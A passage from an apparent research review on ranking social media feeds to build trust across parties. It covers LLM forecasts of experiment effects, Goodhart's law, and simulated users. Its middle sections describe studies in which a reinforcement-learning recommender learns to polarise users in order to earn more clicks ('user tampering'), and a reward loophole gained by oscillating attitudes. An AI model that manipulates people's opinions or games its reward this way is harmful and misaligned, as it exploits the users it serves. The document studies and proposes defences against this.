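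Ashokkumar, Hewitt, Ghezae and Willer tested this in a 2026 *Nature* study using 70 American survey experiments with almost 120,000 participants. Predictions from GPT-4, an OpenAI model from 2023, correlated strongly with the real effects. The working paper, *Predicting Results of Social Science Experiments Using Large Language Models* (Hewitt, Ashokkumar and colleagues), reported a correlation of 0.85, as good as or better than human forecasters achieved. The published study found that accuracy stayed high for experiments whose results weren't public when the model was trained, so the accuracy didn't come only from memorised results.

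Bickley, an economist at Queensland University of Technology, points out in a commentary that the predicted effects were about twice as large as the real ones. This is a smaller problem for ranking than it sounds, because a model that doubled every effect would still put the posts in the right order, and the platform could halve the numbers.

The predictions may be less reliable for ranking messages within one topic, because some of the 0.85 correlation may come from knowing which kinds of experiment tend to have large effects. In a second set of 15 megastudies, which usually compare many treatments on the same outcome, the correlations were lower, though still comparable to those of expert forecasters. A feed choosing between 40 posts about immigration faces this harder task. Matching experts is a modest achievement here, because the experts in the Strengthening Democracy study were badly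 wrong about how the outcomes were related.

Other recent tests of whether models can predict the direction and rough size of effects are also encouraging. *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics? (2026)* gave models only researchers' preregistered plans, and compared their forecasts with results that came out after the models' training data ended. The forecasts were substantially better than predicting zero or the average effect in other papers. Zhu, Hu and colleagues (2026), in *Using Language Models to Predict Group Experiment Results*, simulated people deciding foreign-policy questions alone and in groups. The simulations matched the human results in all three individual experiments, and got the direction right in five of six group comparisons. The group result is weak evidence on its own, because tossing a coin would do at least that well about one time in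 nine.

The failures are concentrated in cases that matter for bridging. *Predicting Field Experiments with Large Language Models (2025)* reports 78% accuracy on 276 field experiments, with more trouble on those about ethnicity, social norms and ethical dilemmas. *The AI interviewer* cites a replication of 154 psychology experiments in which GPT-4 recovered 76% of main effects but only 47% of interactions. In an interaction, the effect of one thing depends on another, as when a message warms Democrats but annoys Republicans. A bridging signal has to detect these cases. Personalised predictions seem even further from working. Gupta (2026) reports in *AI agents not ready to replace humans in behavioral research* that "digital twins" of particular people don't yet replicate their views.

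The most damaging evidence comes from Li and Ji (2026), in *Statistical realism is not evidence that LLMs can estimate treatment effects*. They used three small models to simulate 59,508 participants from 62 countries in an experiment with 11 climate messages, and compared them with simple regressions trained on human data:

| Average error, in percentage points | Language models | Regressions |
|---|---|---|
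| **Individual answers** | 24.3 to 26.1 | 23.0 to 23.7 |
| **Effects of the messages** | 8.7 to 9.4 | 4.3 to 4.4 |

The language models' answers were about as realistic as the regressions', but their errors in estimating effects were twice as large. Choosing the prompt that gave the most realistic answers made the effect estimates worse in eight of nine cases. The errors were largest for outcomes that measured actions rather than beliefs. Climate action was barely correlated with belief in climate change in the human data (0.11), but the correlation was 0.39 in the simulated data. The models seem to have simulated people who act on their opinions.

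One of the three was GPT-4o-mini, the model that predicted Republicans' and Democrats' ratings for the "diverse approval" feed in the Prosocial Ranking Challenge. If researchers found that its ratings closely matched those of real partisans, that would show that it can predict approval. Judging by Li and Ji's results, it would be only weak evidence that the model can predict how a post changes people.

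Newer and larger models, and models trained for the purpose, may well do better. Kolluri, Wu and colleagues trained such a model on 2.9 million answers from 210 experiments (*Finetuning LLMs for Human Behavior Prediction in Social Science Experiments*), and its predictions for unseen studies came 36% closer to the pattern of real answers. But this is again a measure of realism, so the improvement in predicted effects could be larger or smaller.

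A safer use is to combine a model's guesses with a little human data. Bickley notes that GPT-4 and human forecasters together were more accurate than either alone. van Loon and Kanopka (2026), in *Using large language models as a source of human behavioral data*, work out when predictions make a randomised experiment more precise. The simplest version is

corrected average = model's average prediction for all posts + average of (measured − predicted) for the tested posts

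Say a model predicts that 1,000 posts will warm readers by 2 degrees on average. Researchers test 50 of them, chosen at random, and measure an average of 0.9 degrees. The model had predicted 1.9 for those 50, so it overestimated by 1 degree, and the corrected average for all 1,000 posts is 2 − 1 = 1 degree. This corrects the average for the whole category, but the order of the posts within it still depends on the model.

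### Thermometer questions in the feed

Jonathan Stray, who later led the Prosocial Ranking Challenge, proposed collecting the human data on the platform itself. As Ovadya and Thorburn describe the proposal, the platform would put thermometer questions in the feed and link each answer to the posts the user had just seen. Real users would see real posts and give them their normal attention, so nobody would have to guess how a laboratory result carries over to the platform.

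The links alone aren't causal, however, and in politics they could be badly misleading. Suppose a politician is shot, and everyone's rating of the other party drops from 40 degrees to 30 for a day. Posts appealing for calm circulate only on that day, and they raise their readers' ratings to 31. Answers that follow these posts are still 9 degrees colder than answers on ordinary days, so the platform would classify the posts as among its most divisive. Comparing users on the same day removes this problem but leaves others, such as angry people seeking out angry posts.

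If the platform withheld the appeals from a random half of the users due to see them that day, it would find averages of 31 and 30, and so estimate the appeals' effect correctly. The Challenge partly followed this design. Stray and colleagues put one survey question a week, picked at random from five, into participants' feeds, but randomised only the algorithms, not the 196 million items that participants saw.

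Randomising many posts at once would be much cheaper than testing them one by one, because each answer then carries information about every post. Suppose there are 500 candidate posts and each user gets a random 50 of them, so that any one post reaches 10% of users. If the posts' effects simply add up, detecting an effect of 0.03 SD takes

n ≈ 7.84 / (0.03² × 0.1 × 0.9) ≈ 97,000 answers

for all 500 posts together, against nearly 18 million with separate groups. If one user in fifty answers, the platform has to send about 5 million surveys, which a large one could do.

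However, a random tenth of the candidates makes a poor feed, and the posts' effects probably don't simply add up. Many posts will also have effects far below 0.03 SD, and detecting an effect a tenth of that size would take nearly 10 million answers. Even with 97,000 answers, the highest estimate among 500 posts with no effect would typically be about 0.03 SD. The platform would therefore do better to train a predictor on the estimates, as Allen, Watts and Rand did with theirs, than to rank posts by them directly. A model fitted to what the better posts have in common averages out much of the noise.

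## Models and simulations: what happens once a signal is optimised

The feed trials measured what happened in the first weeks or months after researchers changed the ranking for a few thousand people. A platform that adopted a bridging signal would rank on it for years, and everyone who writes for attention would notice. Models and simulations are one way to study that stage, although their results depend heavily on their assumptions.

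### Four variants of Goodhart's law

*Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law* (Manheim and Garrabrant, 2018) distinguishes four ways a measure can fail once it becomes a target: regressional, extremal, causal and adversarial.

Regressional Goodhart comes from noise. Suppose a post's score is its true value plus an independent random error, and that true values and errors vary equally from post to post. A post that scores 4 points above average is then worth only about 2 points above average, because high scorers tend to have lucky errors as well as real merit. Half of the apparent advantage vanishes. For bell-shaped distributions the general rule is

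expected true advantage = apparent advantage × V / (V + E)

where V is the variance of the true values and E is the variance of the errors.

The chosen post is worth less than its score suggests, but still more than a random pick on average. If V and E are both 1 and the platform picks the highest-scoring of 500 posts, that post typically scores about 4.3 and is worth about 2.1. A platform that knew the true values would pick a post worth about 3.0, and a random pick would be worth 0 on average.

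*Embedded Agency* (2019) describes this as seemingly the easiest variant to beat, because Bayesian statistics corrects for it by shrinking each score towards the average. Shrinking changes the order only if some scores are noisier than others. With V at 1, a score of 4 with an E of 1 shrinks to 2, but a score of 3 with an E of one third shrinks to 2.25 and moves ahead. Community Notes does something similar by, in effect, starting every note with nine ratings of zero helpfulness.

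Causal signals have this problem too, because experimental estimates of posts' effects are noisy.

El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, prove that optimising a measure too hard can be useless (the weak form of the law) or harmful (the strong form), depending on how common very large gaps between the measure and the goal are. Facebook found that some posts' scores had reached a billion, which suggests that such gaps can occur in a feed. If something bad, such as a furious quarrel, causes an extreme score, the top-scoring post may be worse than one picked at random.

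Extremal Goodhart occurs when optimisation pushes a system outside the range where anyone has observed it. Suppose that seeing x posts a day that both parties like warms a user by 0.1x − 0.002x² degrees, because these posts gradually crowd out conversations with friends. If users currently see between zero and five a day, the data will look like a straight line of 0.1 degrees per post. That line predicts 5 degrees of warming from 50 posts, but the true effect is zero. The best number is 25, and more than 50 would do harm.

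The relationship can also change abruptly. Moderate approval from both sides may indicate a fair-minded post, while the highest approval goes to posts about puppies. Ovadya and Thorburn add that a post might be bridging if one person sees it but not if 10 million do. For example, a politician's kind words about an opponent could warm the few people who see them, but cause a revolt in the politician's own party if everybody heard them.

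Causal Goodhart can't result from selection alone, because it requires an intervention. Suppose trusting people write more civil replies to their opponents. If the platform hides rude replies, the share of civil ones rises, but nobody becomes more trusting. Manheim and Garrabrant call this metric manipulation. Ranking selects among posts, but it also intervenes on users by changing what they see, so feeds are exposed to causal Goodhart too. A causal signal helps most with this variant, since an experiment measures what an intervention does. Such a signal gives no such protection against noise, extremes or cheating.

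Adversarial Goodhart involves people with their own goals. In one form, the "cobra effect", a reward prompts behaviour that defeats its purpose. The name comes from a possibly legendary bounty on dead cobras in colonial India that led people to breed them. Similarly, if a platform paid creators for bridging posts, two of them could repeatedly stage a feud and reconciliation to earn the payment. In other cases nobody offers a reward, and people exploit the measure because they know the platform relies on it, as accounts do when they fake agreement between viewpoints on Community Notes.

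People sometimes game a signal to help others. *Can Users Fix Algorithms?* (2025) presents a model in which users who care even slightly about a minority can have reason to coordinate their ratings so that the system stops suppressing content the minority likes. A bridging system would have trouble telling this apart from manipulation, because in both cases people rate posts for reasons other than what they think of them.

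### When people engage more with a feed they value less

If a user's own preferences conflict, engagement would be a poor proxy for what they value, even without noise or cheating. *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2022) models a user as two decision-makers. "System 1" is impulsive and reacts only to the current item. "System 2" thinks ahead, and the paper treats its preferences as the user's real ones.

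The user sees one item after another. With probability p, an item appeals to system 1 and the user moves on to the next without thinking. Otherwise system 2 decides whether to stay. System 2 gets an average value of v from each item while it is still interested, and after each item it remains interested with probability q. Each item also takes time in which the user could have gained W by doing something else.

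A session therefore has two phases. System 2 enjoys 1/(1 − q) items on average. The user then stays for another p/(1 − p) items on average, because system 1 keeps going although system 2 has had enough. This gives

session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

value to the user = (v − W)/(1 − q) − W × p/(1 − p)

System 2 also decides whether to open the app at all, and doesn't if the expected value is negative. Take v = 2, W = 1 and q = 0.9, and suppose the platform makes its content steadily more "moreish", which means raising p:

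| p | Items per session | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|
| **0** | 10 | 10 |
| **0.5** | 11 | 9 |
| **0.8** | 14 | 6 |
| **0.9** | 19 | 1 |
| **0.91** | 20 | 0 |
| **0.95** | 0 | 0 |

Sessions get longer as the feed gets worse for the user, until the user suddenly quits. Engagement peaks when the feed gives the user no benefit, at p = 10/11 exactly (rounded to 0.91 in the table).

Suppose the platform instead improves its content, so that system 2 stays interested for 14 items on average and p stays at zero. The session is again 14 items long, but it is worth 14 to the user, compared with 6 in the table. The platform can't tell these two cases apart from session lengths alone. An A/B test doesn't help, because it correctly measures the effect on session length in both cases. Even when a signal is causal for engagement, the platform can misjudge value by relying on it.

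Kleinberg and colleagues also look at content that becomes more valuable as it becomes more moreish. If v rises by 0.4 times p in the example above, the user does best when p is 0.5, which gives an 11-item session worth 11. As p rises further, sessions get longer but their value falls, reaching zero when engagement peaks at nearly 24 items. So a platform needn't remove everything with impulsive appeal, but it needs to know when adding more would make the user worse off.

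The platform in this model tries to make users happy but can observe only what they do. Kleinberg and colleagues note that a browser plug-in designed to help users would make the same mistake if it re-ranked posts by the user's activity. They suggest that platforms use small amounts of other data to learn what kind of content they have.

Some of the model's assumptions are convenient rather than realistic: items are independent draws from the same distribution, the feed doesn't adapt during a session, and system 2 correctly forecasts how much time system 1 will waste. The model is too optimistic for users who underestimate that time, because they would keep coming back to a feed with negative value.

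For bridging, the bigger limitation is that the model counts only what the user gains. If people favour their own political side even on reflection, as Milli and colleagues suggest, a platform that served system 2 perfectly might still show them attacks on their opponents. The model gives a good reason not to treat engagement as approval, but it doesn't show a platform how to find bridging posts.

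### A reason to manipulate

If engagement is the wrong target, a platform might instead reward its system directly for increasing trust. This would be a causal signal for the right outcome, but some ways of changing people's attitudes are bad. A system rewarded for narrowing the thermometer gap could do so by hiding true reports of the other party's misconduct, or by making users think worse of their own party.

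It could also exploit the way the platform measures success. Suppose the system earns a point for every degree a user warms and loses nothing when the user cools. It would earn 60 points a year by moving someone from 40 degrees to 35 and back each month, even though that person ends the year no warmer. Designers can close this loophole by counting net change, but they have to anticipate it.

The danger is greatest with reinforcement learning, in which software learns by trial and error which sequences of actions earn the most reward over time. *User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) defines "user tampering" as such a recommender manipulating a user's opinions because this brings more engagement later. The paper's test compares what the system learned with what it would have learned if recommendations couldn't affect preferences. If the two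 differ, the system is exploiting its influence.

Kasirzadeh and Evans simulated a recommender that shows each user 30 posts from left-wing, centrist or right-wing sources and earns a point per click. One simulated user clicks on 40% of left-wing posts and 10% of the others. They assumed that posts from the opposing side make users more partisan, and so more likely to click on their own side's posts.

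The system used roughly the first quarter of the posts to infer the left-wing users' politics. It then mostly showed them right-wing posts, which they rarely clicked on but which made them more partisan. In the second half it showed them left-wing posts, which they now clicked on more often. It did the reverse with right-wing users, but did not try to shift the centrist, since doing so would not have increased clicks. The same strategy appeared with simulated users that were not part of its training.

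The simulation shows that an ordinary learning algorithm will find such a strategy if one exists. It doesn't show that one exists on real platforms, because the polarising effect was an assumption. Kasirzadeh and Evans based it partly on Bail and colleagues' Twitter experiment, but the Facebook trial that gave people more posts from the other side found no increase in affective polarisation. Their comparison policy, which chose at random for ten posts and then stuck with the most-clicked source, earned rewards similar to those of the trained policy. Kasirzadeh and Evans find it alarming that training kept converging on tampering for so little benefit. The small benefit also means that a platform in this position would lose very little by ruling tampering out.

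### Trying to limit the influence

One proposal is to predict how a recommender will change people before anyone deploys it. Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022), in *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, train a model on users' past choices and use it to simulate how their preferences would develop under a new system. They then compare the result with a "safe" development, such as how preferences would change if the recommendations were random. The penalty is

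penalty = sum over time of (value of the chosen item to the user as the feed has changed them − value of the same item to the user as they would otherwise have been)

If a user comes to value the videos they watch at 0.9, but would have valued them at 0.4 had the feed been random, the difference of 0.5 counts against the system. In simulations, a reinforcement-learning recommender scored 35% worse on this measure than one that considered only the next choice, which in turn scored 40% worse than a recommender trained with this difference as a penalty. The penalised system still produced engagement. Carroll and colleagues admit that the method will also penalise some harmless systems, since nobody can list every safe way for a person to change.

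A bridging feed is meant to make people warmer towards their opponents than a random feed would, but the penalty would count that change against it. To be used for bridging, the method would have to exempt this change and penalise only the others, such as a change in someone's views on abortion.

*Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (Farquhar, Carey and Everitt, 2022) tries to remove a system's incentive to manipulate, rather than measure the damage. It calls something "delicate" if it is hard to say what it should be and easy to abuse, and gives political beliefs as a possible example. The system is rewarded only for effects that don't pass through the delicate thing.

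Their simplest illustration is an agent walking to an ice cream. The long path earns 1 point because the ice cream melts. The short path earns 10, but a person is blocking it, and an ordinary agent pushes them into the river. Farquhar and colleagues treat the person's position as delicate and calculate the reward as if that person were still on the path. Pushing then gains nothing, so the agent takes the long way. If the person falls in by accident, the agent takes the short path, because it adapts to events it had no incentive to cause.

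In a feed, the system would get credit for the clicks a recommendation would have earned if it had not changed the user's preferences. Farquhar and colleagues tested this in a simulation with ten types of user and ten types of article. Preferences drifted less than with ordinary training, and accuracy was about the same. But preferences still drifted, and even random recommendations caused some drift, because the simulated users came to like whatever they saw. Removing the incentive to change preferences is therefore not enough if good recommendations have harmful side effects, such as when the posts a user finds most interesting also radicalise them.

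A bridging system can't treat feelings towards the other party as delicate in this sense, because its purpose is to change them. It could treat other things that way, for example by giving credit for warmth that comes from understanding opponents better but not for warmth that comes from abandoning one's own opinions. Estimating how much warmth comes from each would be very hard. Farquhar and colleagues point out that, beyond a single step, experiments can't identify such effects without further assumptions.

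### Every ranking influences people

Ovadya and Thorburn acknowledge the worry that bridging tries to influence a population and may not respect people's agency, but reply that a similar argument might apply to any system that allocates attention. Carroll and colleagues likewise say that any recommender will influence preferences to some extent, and the miniature-feed experiment described by the Max Planck Institute for Human Development supports this. A platform can't avoid the problem by using a chronological feed, since that also affects people.

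The reply is correct that influence is unavoidable, but this doesn't justify searching for the most effective way to change people's attitudes. A chronological feed may make a user more hostile by accident, whereas a system rewarded for attitude change will keep looking for whatever method changes attitudes most.

Limiting how much a system can influence people answers part of the objection. *Constructive Alignment* (2026) proposes "bounded influence", which caps how far a system may shift a person's preferences from a baseline, both in total and in a single step. A platform could stop counting any warming beyond 3 degrees, so the system would not be rewarded for producing more. Someone still has to choose the baseline. *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* (2024) compares eight definitions of what a system should aim for when it can change people's preferences,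 and finds that each may either fail to prevent undesirable influence or be too cautious to be practical.

Another answer is to let the people affected choose the target. Ovadya and Thorburn think such decisions should reflect democracy and subsidiarity, the principle that decisions should be made at the most local level that can handle them. They add that companies already make these decisions, often with less benevolent aims. A vote on whether a feed should aim for trust between parties wouldn't settle how the system may pursue that aim, so voters would also need a say in the methods.

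This gives heuristic signals an advantage. A rule that demotes insults can be inspected, and it involves no search for new ways to change minds. A platform could rank on such rules and use causal evidence from experiments only as a metric, to check whether the rules raise trust. It would give up some effectiveness, but it could tell users plainly what the feed does. This approach would also reduce the risk of misuse, because a model that predicts which posts make people warmer towards their opponents can equally well identify posts that make them colder.

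### Creators learn what pays

In *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, a November commentary in the Harvard Kennedy School *Misinformation Review*, Clementson (2026) argues that debates about feeds neglect their effect on creators. Ranking rewards some messages, and people who post learn what spreads, which gradually changes what anyone can see. Clementson calls this a "selection environment" and thinks it explains how findings about short-term persuasion can be mixed even though the risks to the whole system are serious.

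A trial with a few thousand users could miss large effects that appear only when the ranking changes for everyone and authors adapt. Suppose, for illustration, that 10% of the posts people see are hostile, and a new ranking cuts that share to 5% in a trial. If the platform then changed everyone's feed and authors wrote 30% fewer hostile posts because those no longer found an audience, the share would fall to 3.5%. But authors might instead learn to express contempt in ways that the classifier misses. The platform's measured share could then still be 3.5% while the true share rose to 8%. The trial result is therefore not a lower bound on the benefit, because authors' responses could add to it or cancel it.

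Clementson's argument is plausible, but the mixed findings don't confirm it, because we would see them whether or not ranking slowly changed the supply of posts.

Creators seem to respond to rewards, as YouTube's padded videos and the political parties' complaints about Facebook suggest. There is much less evidence that they would respond to a bridging signal by writing bridging posts, and the clearest case, the rule change at Community Notes, gave a mixed result. Ovadya and Thorburn acknowledge that creating an incentive for bridging content may be impossible. Attacks on opponents are easy to write and predictably popular with one side, while posts that both sides respect take skill, so creators may respond less to rewards for bridging posts than they did to rewards for attacks.

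### Users affect one another

Trials that randomise individuals also miss effects that pass between users. Suppose a new feed warms a user directly by d degrees, and each user also picks up a share s of the average change among their friends. If everyone gets the new feed,

total change = d + s × total change = d / (1 − s)

With d at 0.7 degrees and s at 0.5, everyone ends up 1.4 degrees warmer. But an ordinary trial would show only 0.7, because people with the new feed and people with the old one have the same mixture of friends, so any warmth that spreads reaches both groups.

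The formula also helps to judge Cunningham's guess that social media's full effect on polarization is 10 or 20 times what the trials would measure. For influence between friends to explain that alone, s would have to be 0.9 or 0.95, meaning people copy nearly all of any change around them. That seems too high, so most of the multiplier would have to come from longer exposure or from changes in what people write. The value of s could even be negative, if people react against friends who seem to be growing less hostile to the other party.

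*Reactive Users vs. Social Recommender Systems* (2025) uses a more detailed model, in which users in a network react both to a recommender and to one another, to compare how far opinions drift under different policies. Models like this can show which assumptions matter, but their parameter values have to come from data. A platform could get that data by randomising whole communities, such as cities or language groups, so that most of a user's friends and many of the authors they read are in the same experimental group. This takes far more users than an ordinary trial, and only the platform could do it.

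### Feeds full of simulated users

Researchers who can't run such a trial can build a small platform and fill it with simulated users, each controlled by a language model. Törnberg, Valeeva and colleagues did this in *Simulating Social Media Using Large Language Models to Evaluate Alternative News Feed Algorithms* (2023). They gave the simulated users personalities based on the American National Election Study, a survey of voters, and had them share news articles and comment on one another's posts. One version showed popular posts from accounts the user followed, another showed popular posts from all users, and a third favoured posts liked by people with opposing politics. The third produced more constructive and less toxic conversation across party lines than the other two.

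Larooij and Törnberg got less encouraging results in *Can We Fix Social Media?* (2025). They simulated users who could post, repost and follow one another on a very simple platform. Partisan echo chambers formed, a small elite gained most of the influence, and polarised voices got extra attention. They tried six remedies, including a chronological feed and a bridging algorithm, but the improvements were modest and some remedies made things worse. The bridging algorithm weakened the link between partisanship and engagement but concentrated attention on even fewer users. They suspect these problems come from a loop in which people repost emotionally, the reposts bring the original posters new followers, and the growing network determines what everyone sees.

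The two results are compatible, because a bridging algorithm could improve the tone of conversations while leaving the structure of the network mostly unchanged. The second simulation is a reason to expect less from re-ranking alone, since the follower network keeps supplying the same kind of posts.

Neither result should count for much until someone checks it against real people. Language models write politely by default, so simulated partisans may be easier to reconcile than real ones. In Li and Ji's tests, realistic answers from simulated people did not guarantee realistic effects, and these simulations are meant to estimate the effect of changing the algorithm. Civil conversation between simulated users also doesn't measure trust. To test whether a bridging signal changes what creators write, a simulation would need users who adapt their posts to gain an audience, roughly as real creators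 do.
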